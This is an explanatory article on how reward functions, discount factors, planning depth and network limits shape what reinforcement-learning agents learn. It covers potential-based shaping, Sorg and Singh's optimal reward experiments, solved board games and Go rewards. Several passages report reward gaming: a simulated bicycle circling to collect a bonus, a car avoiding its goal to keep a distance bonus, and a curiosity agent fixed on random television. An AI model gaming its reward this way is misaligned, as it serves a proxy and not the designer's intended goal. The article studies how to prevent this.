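# How built-in rewards and network design shape what agents learn when optimal play is out of reach

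## Reward, optimal play and the limits of a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers call the program an agent, and whatever it acts in (a board game, a robot's surroundings) its environment. The agent's designers choose the rule that assigns reward, the size of its neural network and how far ahead it plans. These are its innate settings, which it does not learn. An agent that could always find the best possible behaviour would behave in much the same way under many different settings. In most interesting domains no agent can do that, and a small change to a setting can produce a recognisably different way of playing, foraging or cooperating. One can similarly ask how the drives and brains that evolution gave animals and people shape what they learn.

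### A row of seven cells

An agent starts in cell 3 of a row of cells numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. Cell 1 holds a coin worth 1, and cell 7 holds a coin worth 3. The episode ends when the agent picks up either coin.

The state is the agent's situation, which here is just the number of its cell. Its actions are a step left and a step right. After each step, the reward function gives the agent 1 or 3 if it stepped onto a coin and 0 otherwise. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and a strategy is a recognisable pattern in a policy, such as "take whatever is nearest".

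Learning tries to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards usually discounted. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula, which for an agent at the start of an episode comes to

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ the reward after the second, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. From cell 3, the agent reaches the small coin on its second step, so going left returns γ × 1. It reaches the large coin on its fourth step, so going right returns γ³ × 3. At γ = 0.9, left returns 0.9 and right returns about 2.19, so right is better. At γ = 0.5, left returns 0.5 and right returns 0.375, so left is better. The two returns are equal when γ is about 0.58.

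An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on the stated reward. In a world this small, one can find it by working backwards. With γ at 0.9, cell 6 is worth 3, because the next step collects the coin. Cell 5 is worth 0.9 times that, or 2.7, and cells 4 and 3 are worth 2.43 and 2.19. Even cell 2, which is beside the small coin, is worth 1.97 to an agent that walks away from that coin. So the optimal policy is to go right everywhere. These values follow from the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state is the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state.

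A learning agent has no map, so it can't work backwards and starts with a guess for each cell instead. After every step, it moves its guess for the cell it left slightly towards the reward it received plus γ times its guess for the cell it entered. If it explores enough to find both coins, its five guesses settle close to the correct values.

### Solved and unsolved games

Few problems can be reduced to five numbers. Board games are a good example of how quickly the count grows, because their rules are exact and people have counted the positions.

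In a two-player game, the reward usually comes at the end, for example 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Optimal play then means minimax play, in which each player chooses the move with the best result against the opponent's best reply. Solving a game means working out the result of optimal play. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) distinguish three levels of solution in *Checkers Is Solved*. An ultra-weak solution proves the result, but does not necessarily show how to achieve it. A weak solution also gives a policy that achieves the result from the opening position. A strong solution gives the result for every position that can arise.

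Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a seven-by-six grid and try to line up four, has a strong solution. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, classified all 4,531,985,219,092 positions with much the same backward reasoning as in the row of cells. His program works back from the full boards to the empty one. A position is won for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position. It is drawn if no move wins but at least one draws, and otherwise it is lost. The computation took 47 hours on a single processor core and produced an 89.6-gigabyte table. Of the seven opening moves, only the centre column wins, while two draw and four lose. Against the defence that delays the win longest, the first player wins on move 41 of a possible 42.

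Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions and has been only weakly solved, with a proof that both sides can force a draw. The team that solved it started in 1989 and announced the proof in 2007. Their playing program, Chinook, was much stronger than any human by 1996, so for about eleven years checkers had a superhuman player but no solution. Othello has roughly 10²⁸ positions. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reported a computation in which perfect play also ends in a draw.

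Chess is a far larger game. For *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 × 10^44*, John Tromp drew two million random positions and checked which of them a legal game could reach. If a chess table compressed as well as Böck's did, it would need about 10⁴³ bytes. A proof can skip most positions, as the checkers proof did, but nobody has come close to one for chess. Chess was still unsolved during the match between Gukesh and Sindarov in late 2026, as Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem* noted, although the vast majority of games between engines end in draws. Those results make a draw the likely outcome of perfect play, but they don't prove it.

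Each of the 361 points on a 19×19 Go board can be empty, black or white, which gives about 1.74 × 10¹⁷² arrangements, according to MathWorld. Only about 1.2 percent of them, or about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰, are legal. The forum post *Number of legal 19X19 positions computed* (2016) reproduces Tromp's exact count of the legal positions in full.

Programs nevertheless play Go far better than people do. In July 2026 the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Shin had said beforehand that it was "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game. A handicap measures the program's lead over people, but nobody can measure how far KataGo falls short of perfect play, because nobody knows what perfect play is.

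### Why a learner needs a bias

An agent that will never see most positions has to judge new ones by those it has seen. It usually does this with a neural network, a function that takes in a position and outputs either an estimate of the position's value or a choice of move. Training adjusts the network's many numerical weights to fit the positions the agent has seen. The network's output for other positions depends partly on factors outside that experience.

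Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others that fit its experience equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that such bias is unavoidable, because a learner with no preference among the rules that fit its examples has no basis for judging a new case.

In *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995), a learner has to work out which toy blocks are stable on a table. It can perceive size, colour and shape, but only shape matters. Suppose each feature has two values, which makes eight kinds of block, and the learner has seen five of them. Each of the other three kinds could be stable or unstable, so 2³ = 8 different rules still fit everything it has seen. For any unseen block, four of those rules classify it as stable and four as unstable, so the five examples give the learner no basis for predicting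 the other three.

Bias lets a learner generalise but doesn't guarantee that it will do so correctly. A learner restricted to rules about shape can predict how all eight kinds of object behave after seeing one stable cube and one ball that rolls away. But if the cube is red and the ball is blue, a learner restricted to rules about colour would settle just as firmly on the wrong rule.

The no-free-lunch result, usually associated with David Wolpert's work in the 1990s, says that all learners do equally well on cases they have not seen, averaged over every possible rule the world might follow. Poole and Mackworth explain in *7.6 Limitations* of their textbook that learning works in practice because not all rules are equally likely.

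The bias in a reinforcement-learning agent can come from any of its innate settings, including the reward function, discount factor, planning depth, network type and starting weights. Another such setting is the network's capacity, meaning how complex a policy it can represent and learn, which designers usually vary by changing the network's width, depth or number of weights.

In 2019, when Atari video games were a standard test, Hessel and colleagues sorted such settings into two groups. Some shape the agent's objective, such as a discount factor or a cap on the size of rewards. Others shape how the agent interacts with the environment, for example by repeating every action a fixed number of times or by shrinking the screen image and removing its colour. Hessel and colleagues also pointed out that many agents do not train on the objective their designers score them by. The internal reward,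 which the agent is trained to increase, may therefore differ from the designer's reward.

That classification shows where a setting enters the system, but not how it affects behaviour, which depends partly on the agent's limits. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, define a bounded agent as one with four parts: a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule for updating the state after each action and observation, and a policy that acts on the state. The idea goes back to Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality in the 1950s. Every agent that runs on a real computer fits the definition, even the one in the row of cells, which can play optimally. The agents of interest here are those that limits on memory, network, planning depth or experience keep from optimal play, and "limited agent" will refer only to them.

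### Three effects of an innate setting

Changing an innate setting can have three different effects. The row of cells, with γ still at 0.9, is enough to show each of them.

- (a) It can change which policy is optimal. Cap every reward at 1, and the far coin pays no more than the near one. From cell 3 the optimal policy is now to go left.
- (b) It can decide between equally good policies. Put a coin worth 3 at each end, start the agent in cell 4, and left and right tie. The starting weights may settle which way it goes.
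- (c) It can leave the optimum alone and change which policy a limited learner reaches. An agent that plans three steps ahead from cell 3 finds the near coin, misses the far one and goes left, although going right is still optimal.

The later sections mainly cover cases of (c). Observers often mistake (a) and (b) for (c) because in all three, someone changed a setting and the agent started behaving differently. To tell them apart, one has to ask what an agent without limits would do before and after the change.

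Ties are more common than the coin example suggests. A Connect Four program that counts only wins, draws and losses does not distinguish a quick win from a slow one. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, values positions this way and so needs a separate tie-breaking rule to choose the move. Böck added a search for the fastest win. Programs built in these two ways could both play perfectly, even if one won quickly and the other slowly. In checkers, a player following the 2007 proof never loses, but if the opponent blunders, the stored proof may not show how to win. By the minimax standard, a program that exploits blunders and one that does not are equally good from the opening position, though they would have quite different records against people.

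A single experiment can include both (a) and (c). Hessel and colleagues tested discount factors on a chain of nine states, with the agent starting in the middle. A step left gives a reward of −1. A step right gives 2d/9, where d is the distance from the left end, and reaching the right end gives a further 9 and ends the episode. After 5,000 steps of training, a simple learner did best with a discount factor γ between 0.5 and 0.9.

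At γ = 0.95, where the learner did poorly, a short calculation shows that heading straight for the right end is still the optimal policy. The learner failed to find that policy, which is effect (c). At γ = 1, the optimal policy itself changes, which is effect (a). Near the right end, a step right adds more reward than a step left takes away, so if nothing cuts the episode short, an undiscounted agent gains most by moving back and forth forever. Someone who looked only at the scores would see one smooth decline and might well attribute all of it to difficulty in learning.

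Network size does not enter the return, so it cannot change which policy is optimal for the task, but it can break ties or put the optimal policy out of reach. A reward function can have any of these three effects. For example, a suitable bonus for steps to the right would lead the three-step planner to the large coin. The next section, which discusses the foragers, also covers a theorem about which bonuses leave the optimal policy unchanged. Rewarding a Go program for points instead of wins is harder to classify and has its own section.

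The three effects also lead to different predictions about stronger agents. If two agents differ because their rewards have different optima, more computing power should not bring them together and may drive them further apart. If they differ because both fall short of the same optimum, the difference should eventually shrink. For example, the planner turns right when given a fourth step of lookahead. A difference that rests on a tie can last indefinitely, because the reward favors neither behavior. In Connect Four, one can look up optimal play in a table to see which effect is present. No such table exists for Go or a simulated robot, so the evidence has to come from theorems about the reward or from comparing agents of different strength.

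## Foragers that can plan only a few steps ahead

In the row of seven cells, an agent that planned three steps ahead took the coin worth 1 because the coin worth 3 was beyond the end of its plans. A bonus for stepping right would correct that. But an agent tries to increase whatever reward it gets, so it may find ways to collect a bonus without getting closer to the coin. *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes a 1998 example in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They gave it a small bonus for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles.

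### Bonuses that leave the optimal policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses are safe in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a function Φ (phi), called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. For each step from a state s to a state s′, the agent then receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping, and it never changes which policies are optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make the agent's best policy a bad one for the original task, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

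To see why this form works, add up the extra rewards over a plan of d steps that starts in state s₀, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does every later term except the last. Hence

shaped return = original return + γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀)

Every plan from s₀ has the same Φ(s₀), so that term can't affect the choice between plans. If γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed limits, γᵈΦ(s_d) shrinks towards zero as d grows. An agent that looks infinitely far ahead therefore ranks its policies exactly as it did before. With γ at 1, riding the bicycle in a loop back to its starting point would earn Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0, so the agent would have no incentive to circle.

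For an agent that looks only d steps ahead, γᵈΦ(s_d) does not vanish. It scores the last state the agent considers, like a chess program's estimate of who is ahead after searching a few moves deep. Sorg proved that for every such scoring rule there is a shaping reward that ranks plans the same way, and vice versa.

Suppose an agent stands in a long corridor with food worth 1 eight steps to its right. It plans three steps ahead with a discount factor γ of 0.99. No three-step plan reaches the food, so every plan returns 0 and the agent wanders. Now add a shaping reward whose potential Φ is minus the distance to the food. Three steps right leave the agent 5 steps away, for a shaped return of 0.97 × (−5) + 8, or about 3.15. Going right, left and right again leaves it 7 steps away and returns 1.21, while three steps left return −2.67. The agent therefore steps right, and by planning again after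 each step, it reaches the food.

The score of the last state counts for less in deeper plans. At γ = 0.99, its weight is 0.97 at depth 3, 0.37 at depth 100 and 0.007 at depth 500. In the corridor, an agent that plans eight steps ahead sees the food and doesn't need the score.

The best potential would be the value of each state under optimal play. With those values, even a one-step planner plays perfectly, because it is applying the Bellman equation with the correct values. But a designer who has them has already solved the problem. In the corridor, the negative of the distance works as a potential because it ranks the cells in the same order as their true values.

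Many agents don't plan at all. A Q-learning agent corrects its guesses after every step, like the learner in the row of cells, but it keeps a separate guess, called a Q-value, of the return from each action in each state. It uses the best Q-value in a new state as that state's value. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for such agents, shaping has the same effect as starting with different Q-values.

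Suppose one agent gets shaping rewards and starts with every Q-value at 0, while a second gets no shaping but starts with every Q-value in state s equal to Φ(s). After a first step from s to s′ with reward R, the shaped agent's error is R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second agent's error is the same, because it expects γΦ(s′) from the new state and had estimated Φ(s) for the old one. The two make the same corrections from then on, so their Q-values for every action in a state s differ by Φ(s). They therefore rank the actions identically and, under a broad class of rules for choosing actions, behave identically.

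So two innate settings, a reward function and a set of starting values, can produce exactly the same inductive bias. In a Q-learner, the bias fades as experience overwrites the starting values. A depth-limited planner begins every plan afresh, so the score at the end of its plans permanently influences its choices.

### Giving the agent a different reward from the designer's

Shaping helps a limited agent on the condition that the optimal policy stays put. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) dropped that condition. The designer may give the agent any internal reward that helps. The optimal reward problem is to find the internal reward that leads this particular agent, in this particular environment, to the highest designer's return. In symbols,

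R* = the R in 𝓡 that maximises E[U(h) | the agent uses R]

where 𝓡 is the set of reward functions the designer is willing to try, h is the history of everything the agent sees and does, U(h) is the designer's return on that history, and E is the average over chance. If 𝓡 includes the designer's own reward, the best internal reward can't do worse than that.

The best internal reward may look nothing like the designer's reward, though. In one of Sorg's experiments, a Q-learning agent lives in a 6×6 grid with an endless supply of worms in one corner and of fish in another. The designer's reward is 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish. To catch a fish, the agent has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. Sorg gave agents lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best internal reward at each length.

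For lifetimes up to 25,000 steps, the best rewards produced agents that lived on worms, and from 26,000 steps on, agents that fished. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, an agent can learn to fish but has too little time left to benefit, and there the best reward was high for worms and strongly negative for fish, the reverse of the designer's ranking. At 26,000 steps, the best reward became positive for fish and negative for worms, so that worms wouldn't distract the agent from learning to fish. Agents with the designer's reward switched to fishing only at lifetimes of about 40,000 steps.

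The switching point also depended on how often the agent took random actions. An agent that took them more often ate its bait by accident more often, so its life had to be longer before fishing was worth teaching.

Sorg and colleagues present the general claim by comparing six kinds of agent. An agent has settings besides its reward, such as its planning depth. A designer can choose these casually, choose the best ones the hardware allows, or choose them without any limits.

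| | Settings chosen by habit | Best settings within the limits | No limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Designer's reward** | Conventional agent | Best conventional agent | Unlimited agent with the designer's reward |
| **Best internal reward** | Conventional agent with a better reward | Best possible limited agent | Best possible agent |

Performance can only improve from left to right or from top to bottom, because each move gives the designer more options. Sorg and colleagues argue that the lower agent in the middle column will often be strictly better. They also conjecture that this advantage disappears when the agent's limits are removed. As they word it, the best possible limited agent equals the best possible agent. But their reason is that an unlimited agent can already maximise the designer's reward, which supports only a tie within the last column. Sorg's thesis states that tie as a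 fact.

It is almost true by definition, since "no limits" allows any behaviour. How quickly the advantage shrinks as the limits loosen is harder to determine, and the evidence comes from experiments. These compare the two agents in the left-hand column, because finding the best settings is usually intractable.

### Worms, dark rooms and fans

The main test world is a 3×3 grid. Its rows are corridors that join only at the left edge, and a worm lies at the right end of one of them. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two rows. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. The agent needs five or six moves to reach the next worm and one more action to eat it, so a perfect forager averages one worm every 6⅓ steps, or about 0.158 worms per step.

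The agent learns how the world works by counting what followed each action in each state. At every step it compares all plans of d steps, using its counts to predict their outcomes, and takes the first action of the best plan. If several plans tie, it picks one at random. From the least favourable position it has to look 8 steps ahead to find any reward, so an agent with a smaller d often sees none, like the agent in the corridor.

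Sorg and colleagues gave it an internal reward with two parts:

R = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took this action in this state. The second part of the reward is zero if the agent took the action on the previous step, 0.5β₂ after a gap of 2 steps, and 0.9β₂ after 10. Because this recency reward is larger for actions the agent hasn't taken lately, the agent explores the grid systematically instead of drifting when no worm is within its planning range. For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best β₁ and β₂, then ran the agent with those values 200 times for 200,000 steps.

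At planning depth 0, the agent acts at random whatever its reward. At depth 8 and above, the designer's reward already produces optimal behaviour, so no internal reward can improve on it. Internal rewards help most at intermediate depths, where the best one sometimes improves performance as much as two extra steps of lookahead.

Sorg later showed that when an agent's only limitation is short plans, shaping with the best potential works at least as well as any other reward, so shaping could have matched the recency reward here. But a good potential has to reflect where the food is, while the recency reward requires no knowledge of the environment.

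In the next experiment, there was no limit on how far ahead the agent could plan, but it could see the worm only when they were in the same cell. The agent observed only its own location, whether it had just eaten and whether a worm was present. It treated these observations as the complete state, although the worm's possible locations also depend on which corridors the agent has searched since its last meal.

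With the designer's reward, this agent ate 0.0000086 worms per step, or fewer than two in 200,000 steps. An agent moving at random ate 0.0060 per step, about 700 times as many. The planner fails because it once found food at the end of some corridor, and it uses its counts to estimate the chance of finding food there again. Each empty visit lowers the estimate, but never to zero, so it keeps trying the same place. The new worm is in another corridor and will stay there until the agent eats it.

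The best internal reward raised the rate to 0.0745 worms per step. Its weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for recency, so the recency reward was strong enough to make the agent move on even when its model wrongly predicted food nearby. An agent that kept track of which corridors it had searched reached 0.1153. This is close to the maximum of 0.1154, since the most efficient search takes 8⅔ steps per worm on average. The recency reward thus brought the agent to almost two-thirds of the best possible rate without correcting its model.

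Shaping can't help this agent because the agent plans to unlimited depth, where γᵈΦ(s_d) is zero. It would stay stuck at the same empty corridor with any potential.

The same is true of the agent in the Dark Room experiment, where the worm alternates between the two right-hand corners of the grid. The short route between them passes through a dark room two cells long, and the agent can't tell the two cells apart. With the designer's reward, the agent repeatedly enters and leaves the room on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side.

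Here the internal reward had three parts: a reward for eating, a small reward for actions the agent had rarely tried, and a penalty for visiting places where the agent's model was wrong. Because movement in this world is partly random, the penalty had to distinguish chance outcomes from a faulty model. It did so by averaging the model's recent errors before squaring them. If the model's probabilities are correct, positive and negative errors roughly cancel, but in the dark room they don't. The agent learned to avoid the room and take the long way round.

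Sorg and colleagues then put a similar agent in a world where a powerful fan blew it away from the worm. The agent's model couldn't represent the link between the wind's direction and the worm's position. With the designer's reward, the agent tried to push through the wind. The results, in worms per step, were as follows.

| | Hidden worm | Dark Room | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.0060 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
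| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best internal reward found | 0.0745 | 0.0895 | 0.0806 |
| Comparison agent | 0.1153 | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

In the last two columns, the comparison agent is the best one that avoids the dark room or the fan. An agent that could keep track of its position in the dark would probably take the short route and do better than 0.0903.

The internal rewards also worked in worlds for which Sorg and colleagues hadn't tuned them. The reward tuned in the fan world scored 0.0896 in the Dark Room, and the reward tuned in the Dark Room scored 0.0782 in the fan world. Rounding the weights to 0.25, −1 and 0.05 made little difference in either world. The two worlds are very similar, so these results are modest evidence that a penalty for places the agent can't model compensates for a weakness of the agent, rather than just suiting one map.

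The fifth experiment used a standard test problem, the acrobot, a two-jointed arm that has to swing its tip above a line. The agent was a Q-learner that divided the arm's angles and speeds into bins. An internal reward of roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1 helped at every resolution except the coarsest, where the bins were too large for the agent to make use of height. At many resolutions, changing the reward improved performance more than changing the number of bins.

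### Why a stronger agent would do worse with these rewards

The recency reward continues indefinitely and is not the difference of a potential, which would be a problem for an agent with no limits.

With weights of 0.147 on food and 0.989 on recency, perfect foraging in the grid with visible worms would earn an agent 0.147 × 0.158, or about 0.023 per step, from food. The agent would return to eat in the same place about every 19 steps. But the grid has nine cells and five actions, and an agent can go through 44 combinations of cell and action, many of them walking into walls, before repeating one. Lengthening the gap between repeats from 19 steps to 44 would earn about 0.03 more per step from the recency part, which is more than all the food is worth. An agent that could plan without limit would therefore leave worms uneaten and spend much of its time walking into walls.

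The recency reward changes which policy is optimal (effect (a) in the previous section). Sorg and colleagues used it to correct a case of effect (c), in which a limited agent misses the designer's optimum. This makes it harder to predict how the agent would behave with more planning power. More planning power eventually brings an agent with a shaping reward to the designer's optimum, but it may bring an agent with a recency reward closer only up to a point and then lead it away.

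The fishing experiment shows a similar effect when the agent's lifetime varies instead of its planning power. Sorg took the reward that was best for a lifetime of 25,000 steps and let an agent with that reward run longer. It kept eating worms at the same slow rate, and by step 26,000 an agent with the fishing reward had overtaken it. A designer who watched only the first 25,000 steps would have picked the wrong reward for a longer life.

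### Evolution as the designer

Natural selection is in the position of a designer who scores animals by how many offspring they leave but can give them other things to want. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treated the optimal reward problem in this way, with biological fitness as the designer's reward. They didn't simulate evolution itself, but searched directly for the reward functions that would have done best. (Evolved reward biases in social games come up in the section on simulated animals.)

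Singh and colleagues' main world is a 6×6 grid of four rooms with boxes in two of its corners. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, it has one step to eat before the food escapes, and the open box then closes with a probability of 0.1 per step. Fitness is the amount of food eaten. They tried 54,000 reward functions on Q-learning agents. In one version, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps, while in another the boxes were empty for the first half of a 20,000-step life.

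In both versions, the best reward function favoured opening boxes as well as eating. In the version where food arrived late, it penalised hunger by 0.05 per step in most situations but by only 0.01 when a box was half open. The agent therefore spent its early life, before there was any food, playing with the boxes, and when food arrived it already knew where they were and how to open them.

Agents with the best reward that tracked fitness alone mostly waited beside one box until it closed, while agents with the best reward overall ran back and forth between the two boxes. Running is faster because the walk takes fewer than 10 steps on average and the wait takes 10.

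Shaping would not have worked here, because Wiewiora showed that it amounts to giving the agent a set of starting guesses. Thousands of steps with empty boxes would have overwritten a favourable guess about opening them.

Singh and colleagues also ran the forager with the hidden worm for lifetimes of 10,000 steps. It ate an average of 409 worms with the best reward, 61 when moving at random and 1.09 when rewarded only for eating. With that last reward, it ate fewer than two worms even in 200,000 steps, which suggests that it typically ate one worm and then got stuck for the rest of its life.

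Psychologists distinguish intrinsic motivation, such as curiosity, from extrinsic motivation, such as hunger. Singh and colleagues conclude that the difference is one of degree, because both are built-in rewards that predict reproductive success, some more directly than others. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels made a similar argument in 2006. In their account, people stay afraid of a snake they know is harmless because the fear evolved to compensate for poor judgement about snakes. A being that fully understood the world would do better if it wanted only descendants.

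In *The Pursuit of Happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) applied the same approach to two familiar obstacles to happiness. People quickly get used to improvements in their lives, and they compare what they have with what they might have had. In the simulations, an agent's internal reward depended on the task's own reward and on how that reward compared with the agent's expectations and with an aspiration level. Agents that made these comparisons learned faster and collected more of the task's reward in a wide range of environments, although they were less happy, as measured by their internal reward. Dissatisfaction drove them to explore, but agents that weighted these comparisons heavily did poorly when many options were about equally good, because they kept searching for something better.

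Both studies show that a drive could have been useful to a limited learner, but not that evolution produced it for that reason. Their results also depend on which environments and reward functions the researchers chose.

### Planning less far with a poor model

The discount factor can also compensate for an agent's limits. In Sorg's foraging experiments, the designer cared about the undiscounted long-run average of worms per step, but the agents used a γ of 0.99. Sorg notes that discounting encourages a depth-limited planner to collect food promptly instead of waiting until the end of its plan, and counts this as another case of giving an agent a goal that differs from the designer's.

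*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza, Singh and Lewis, 2015) gives another reason a lower discount factor can help. An agent that learns its model from limited experience gets some details wrong, and the further ahead it plans, the more those errors can affect its choice.

For example, suppose a coin worth 1 lies two steps to an agent's left. The agent's faulty map also shows a coin worth 3 six steps to the right, but that coin doesn't exist. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent values the real coin at 0.9 and the imaginary one at 0.9⁵ × 3, or about 1.77, so it goes right. With γ = 0.6, the values are 0.6 and about 0.23, so it takes the real coin. The agent therefore does better planning with γ = 0.6, even if the designer scores it with γ = 0.9.

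Jiang and colleagues explain this as a form of overfitting, in which a learner with too many rules to choose from picks one that fits chance patterns in its data. If the reward function is fixed and only the map varies, the same policy is best on every map when γ is 0, because only the next reward matters. As γ rises, more policies are best on at least one map, so the agent has more ways to be misled. A low γ thus acts as an inductive bias towards simple policies. The best γ rises as the agent gathers data, so a short horizon that helps an agent with little data will hold back one with an accurate map. In social settings, discounting also affects whether agents cooperate, which is discussed with the apple-sharing and hunting agents.

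### What it costs to find a better reward

These gains don't account for the computing time needed to find the reward. Singh and colleagues simulated whole lifetimes for each of their 54,000 candidate rewards. A designer could have used that time for deeper planning instead, which solves the problem outright in a 3×3 grid.

In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) counted the computing time spent searching for a good internal reward. Their agent divides its time between a component that tries out internal rewards, judging them by the designer's reward, and one that plans with the current internal reward. In a 5×3 foraging grid, this agent beat a conventional planner when there was less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the conventional planner did better by planning deeply with the designer's own reward, and it was optimal at a depth of 11 steps.

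Othello is far larger, so it better tests whether the idea works beyond toy worlds. Bratman and colleagues used UCT, a planner that samples possible continuations instead of checking them all. Learning a reward nearly doubled the time per move at the setting that required the most computation. But given the same time per move, the agents that learned their rewards won more often, because they needed fewer and shorter samples.

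Sorg's own Othello experiments help explain when an unrestricted reward is worth having. If two plans share the same start and end positions but take different routes, potential-based shaping adds the same amount to both, while an unrestricted reward can favour one route. This makes no difference to a planner limited only by depth. It matters for UCT, whose value estimates are inaccurate all along the route because its early samples include many bad moves. With plans 2 moves long, unrestricted rewards did no better than the best potentials. At 16 moves they were clearly better. At 32 moves, the best examples of each kind that Sorg found were about equal.

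In both sets of experiments, the opponent was a fixed program with a small search budget, so the results measure improvement against that opponent, not general strength at Othello. The rewards were also simple, with one weight per board square.

### Exploration bonuses with a guarantee

Curiosity bonuses are common in larger systems, where they sometimes backfire. An agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict may sit in front of a television showing random channels. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) extends the shaping theorem to cover such bonuses. The potential now depends on where the agent is and on its whole history, which determines what it has learned. The bonus at each step is still γ times the new potential, minus the old potential.

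They proved that in meta-learning, where an outer program trains a learner to be good at learning, history-based potentials never change which learner is best, and they are the only bonuses with that guarantee. For an ordinary agent that learns a single task, their proof also requires that the potential never falls and has an upper limit, as with the number of different places visited so far. Such a potential eventually has almost no room left to rise, so the bonus can no longer outweigh the real reward.

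One test of this used a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. When the car received a direct bonus for distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal so it could keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential removed that problem but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost reward whenever it rolled back to gain momentum. When the potential was the greatest distance reached so far, the car learned to reach the goal sooner and did not exploit the bonus.

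The extra condition rules out the recency reward, which rises and falls for as long as the agent lives. This continual change helps the forager with the hidden worm. Because its model never becomes accurate, it needs a reason to move on after every meal, and a bonus that fades would eventually leave it stuck again. Sorg and colleagues had already pointed out that some limited agents do best by exploring forever.

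A guarantee about the optimal policy is also little help in predicting how fast a limited agent will learn. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested several earlier methods for keeping curiosity bonuses from changing which policy is optimal. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare, none did better than an ordinary curiosity bonus with no guarantee.

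Their own method adjusts the bonus only when it would change which action is best, and only by enough to prevent that. It outperformed both the ordinary bonus and the earlier safe methods. However, the proof that it preserves the optimal policy applies to an ideal version that knows the true value of every action. In practice, the method uses the agent's estimates, which are likely to be least accurate in the parts of the game the agent hasn't explored yet.

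## Go programs rewarded for winning or for points

The foragers' designers had to invent rewards that would help a weak planner, but the rules of Go already supply two. After each game, a program can get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, or it can get the margin, the number of points by which it won or lost. A perfect player would win the same positions with either reward, but imperfect programs play quite differently depending on which one they get.

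Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Each point a player occupies or surrounds at the end adds 1 to that player's score (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Black moves first, so White gets compensation called komi, typically 7.5 points. On a 9×9 board, which has 81 points, suppose Black finishes with 45 and White with 36. Black wins by 45 − 36 − 7.5 = 1.5. If one of Black's points had gone to White instead, the count would be 44 to 37 and White would win by 0.5. Black's win reward would drop from 1 to 0, while the margin would change by only 2 points out of a range of 162.

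### Why a perfect player could use either reward

Let M(s) be the final margin, from one player's side, if both players play perfectly for points from position s. In a finished game, M is the actual margin. Before that, one can work it out backwards:

M(s) = the largest M(s′) if it is the player's turn, and the smallest M(s′) if it is the opponent's

where s′ stands for the positions one move away. A points-optimal move leaves M unchanged, and no reply by the opponent can lower it. A player who starts from a position with M = 1.5 and always makes points-optimal moves therefore finishes at least 1.5 points ahead, and wins. If M is negative, the opponent can keep it negative in the same way, so there was no win to give up.

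A policy that is optimal for winning need not be optimal for points. In a position with M = 10.5, a move that loses 10 points still wins by half a point, so it earns the same win reward as the best move. Switching from points to wins therefore keeps every points-optimal policy optimal but makes many other policies optimal too. This is effect (b) from the first section, in which a setting selects among equally good policies.

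When a program is rewarded only for winning, every move in a lost position has the same value, because each one loses against perfect play. The empty 9×9 board may be such a position for Black. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2020) trained a Go program of the same name twice on that board, and both runs led to an estimate of 7 points for the fair komi, at which perfect play would end in a tie. If that estimate is right, Black loses by half a point under perfect play at the usual komi of 7.5, and the win reward gives Black no reason to prefer one first move to another.

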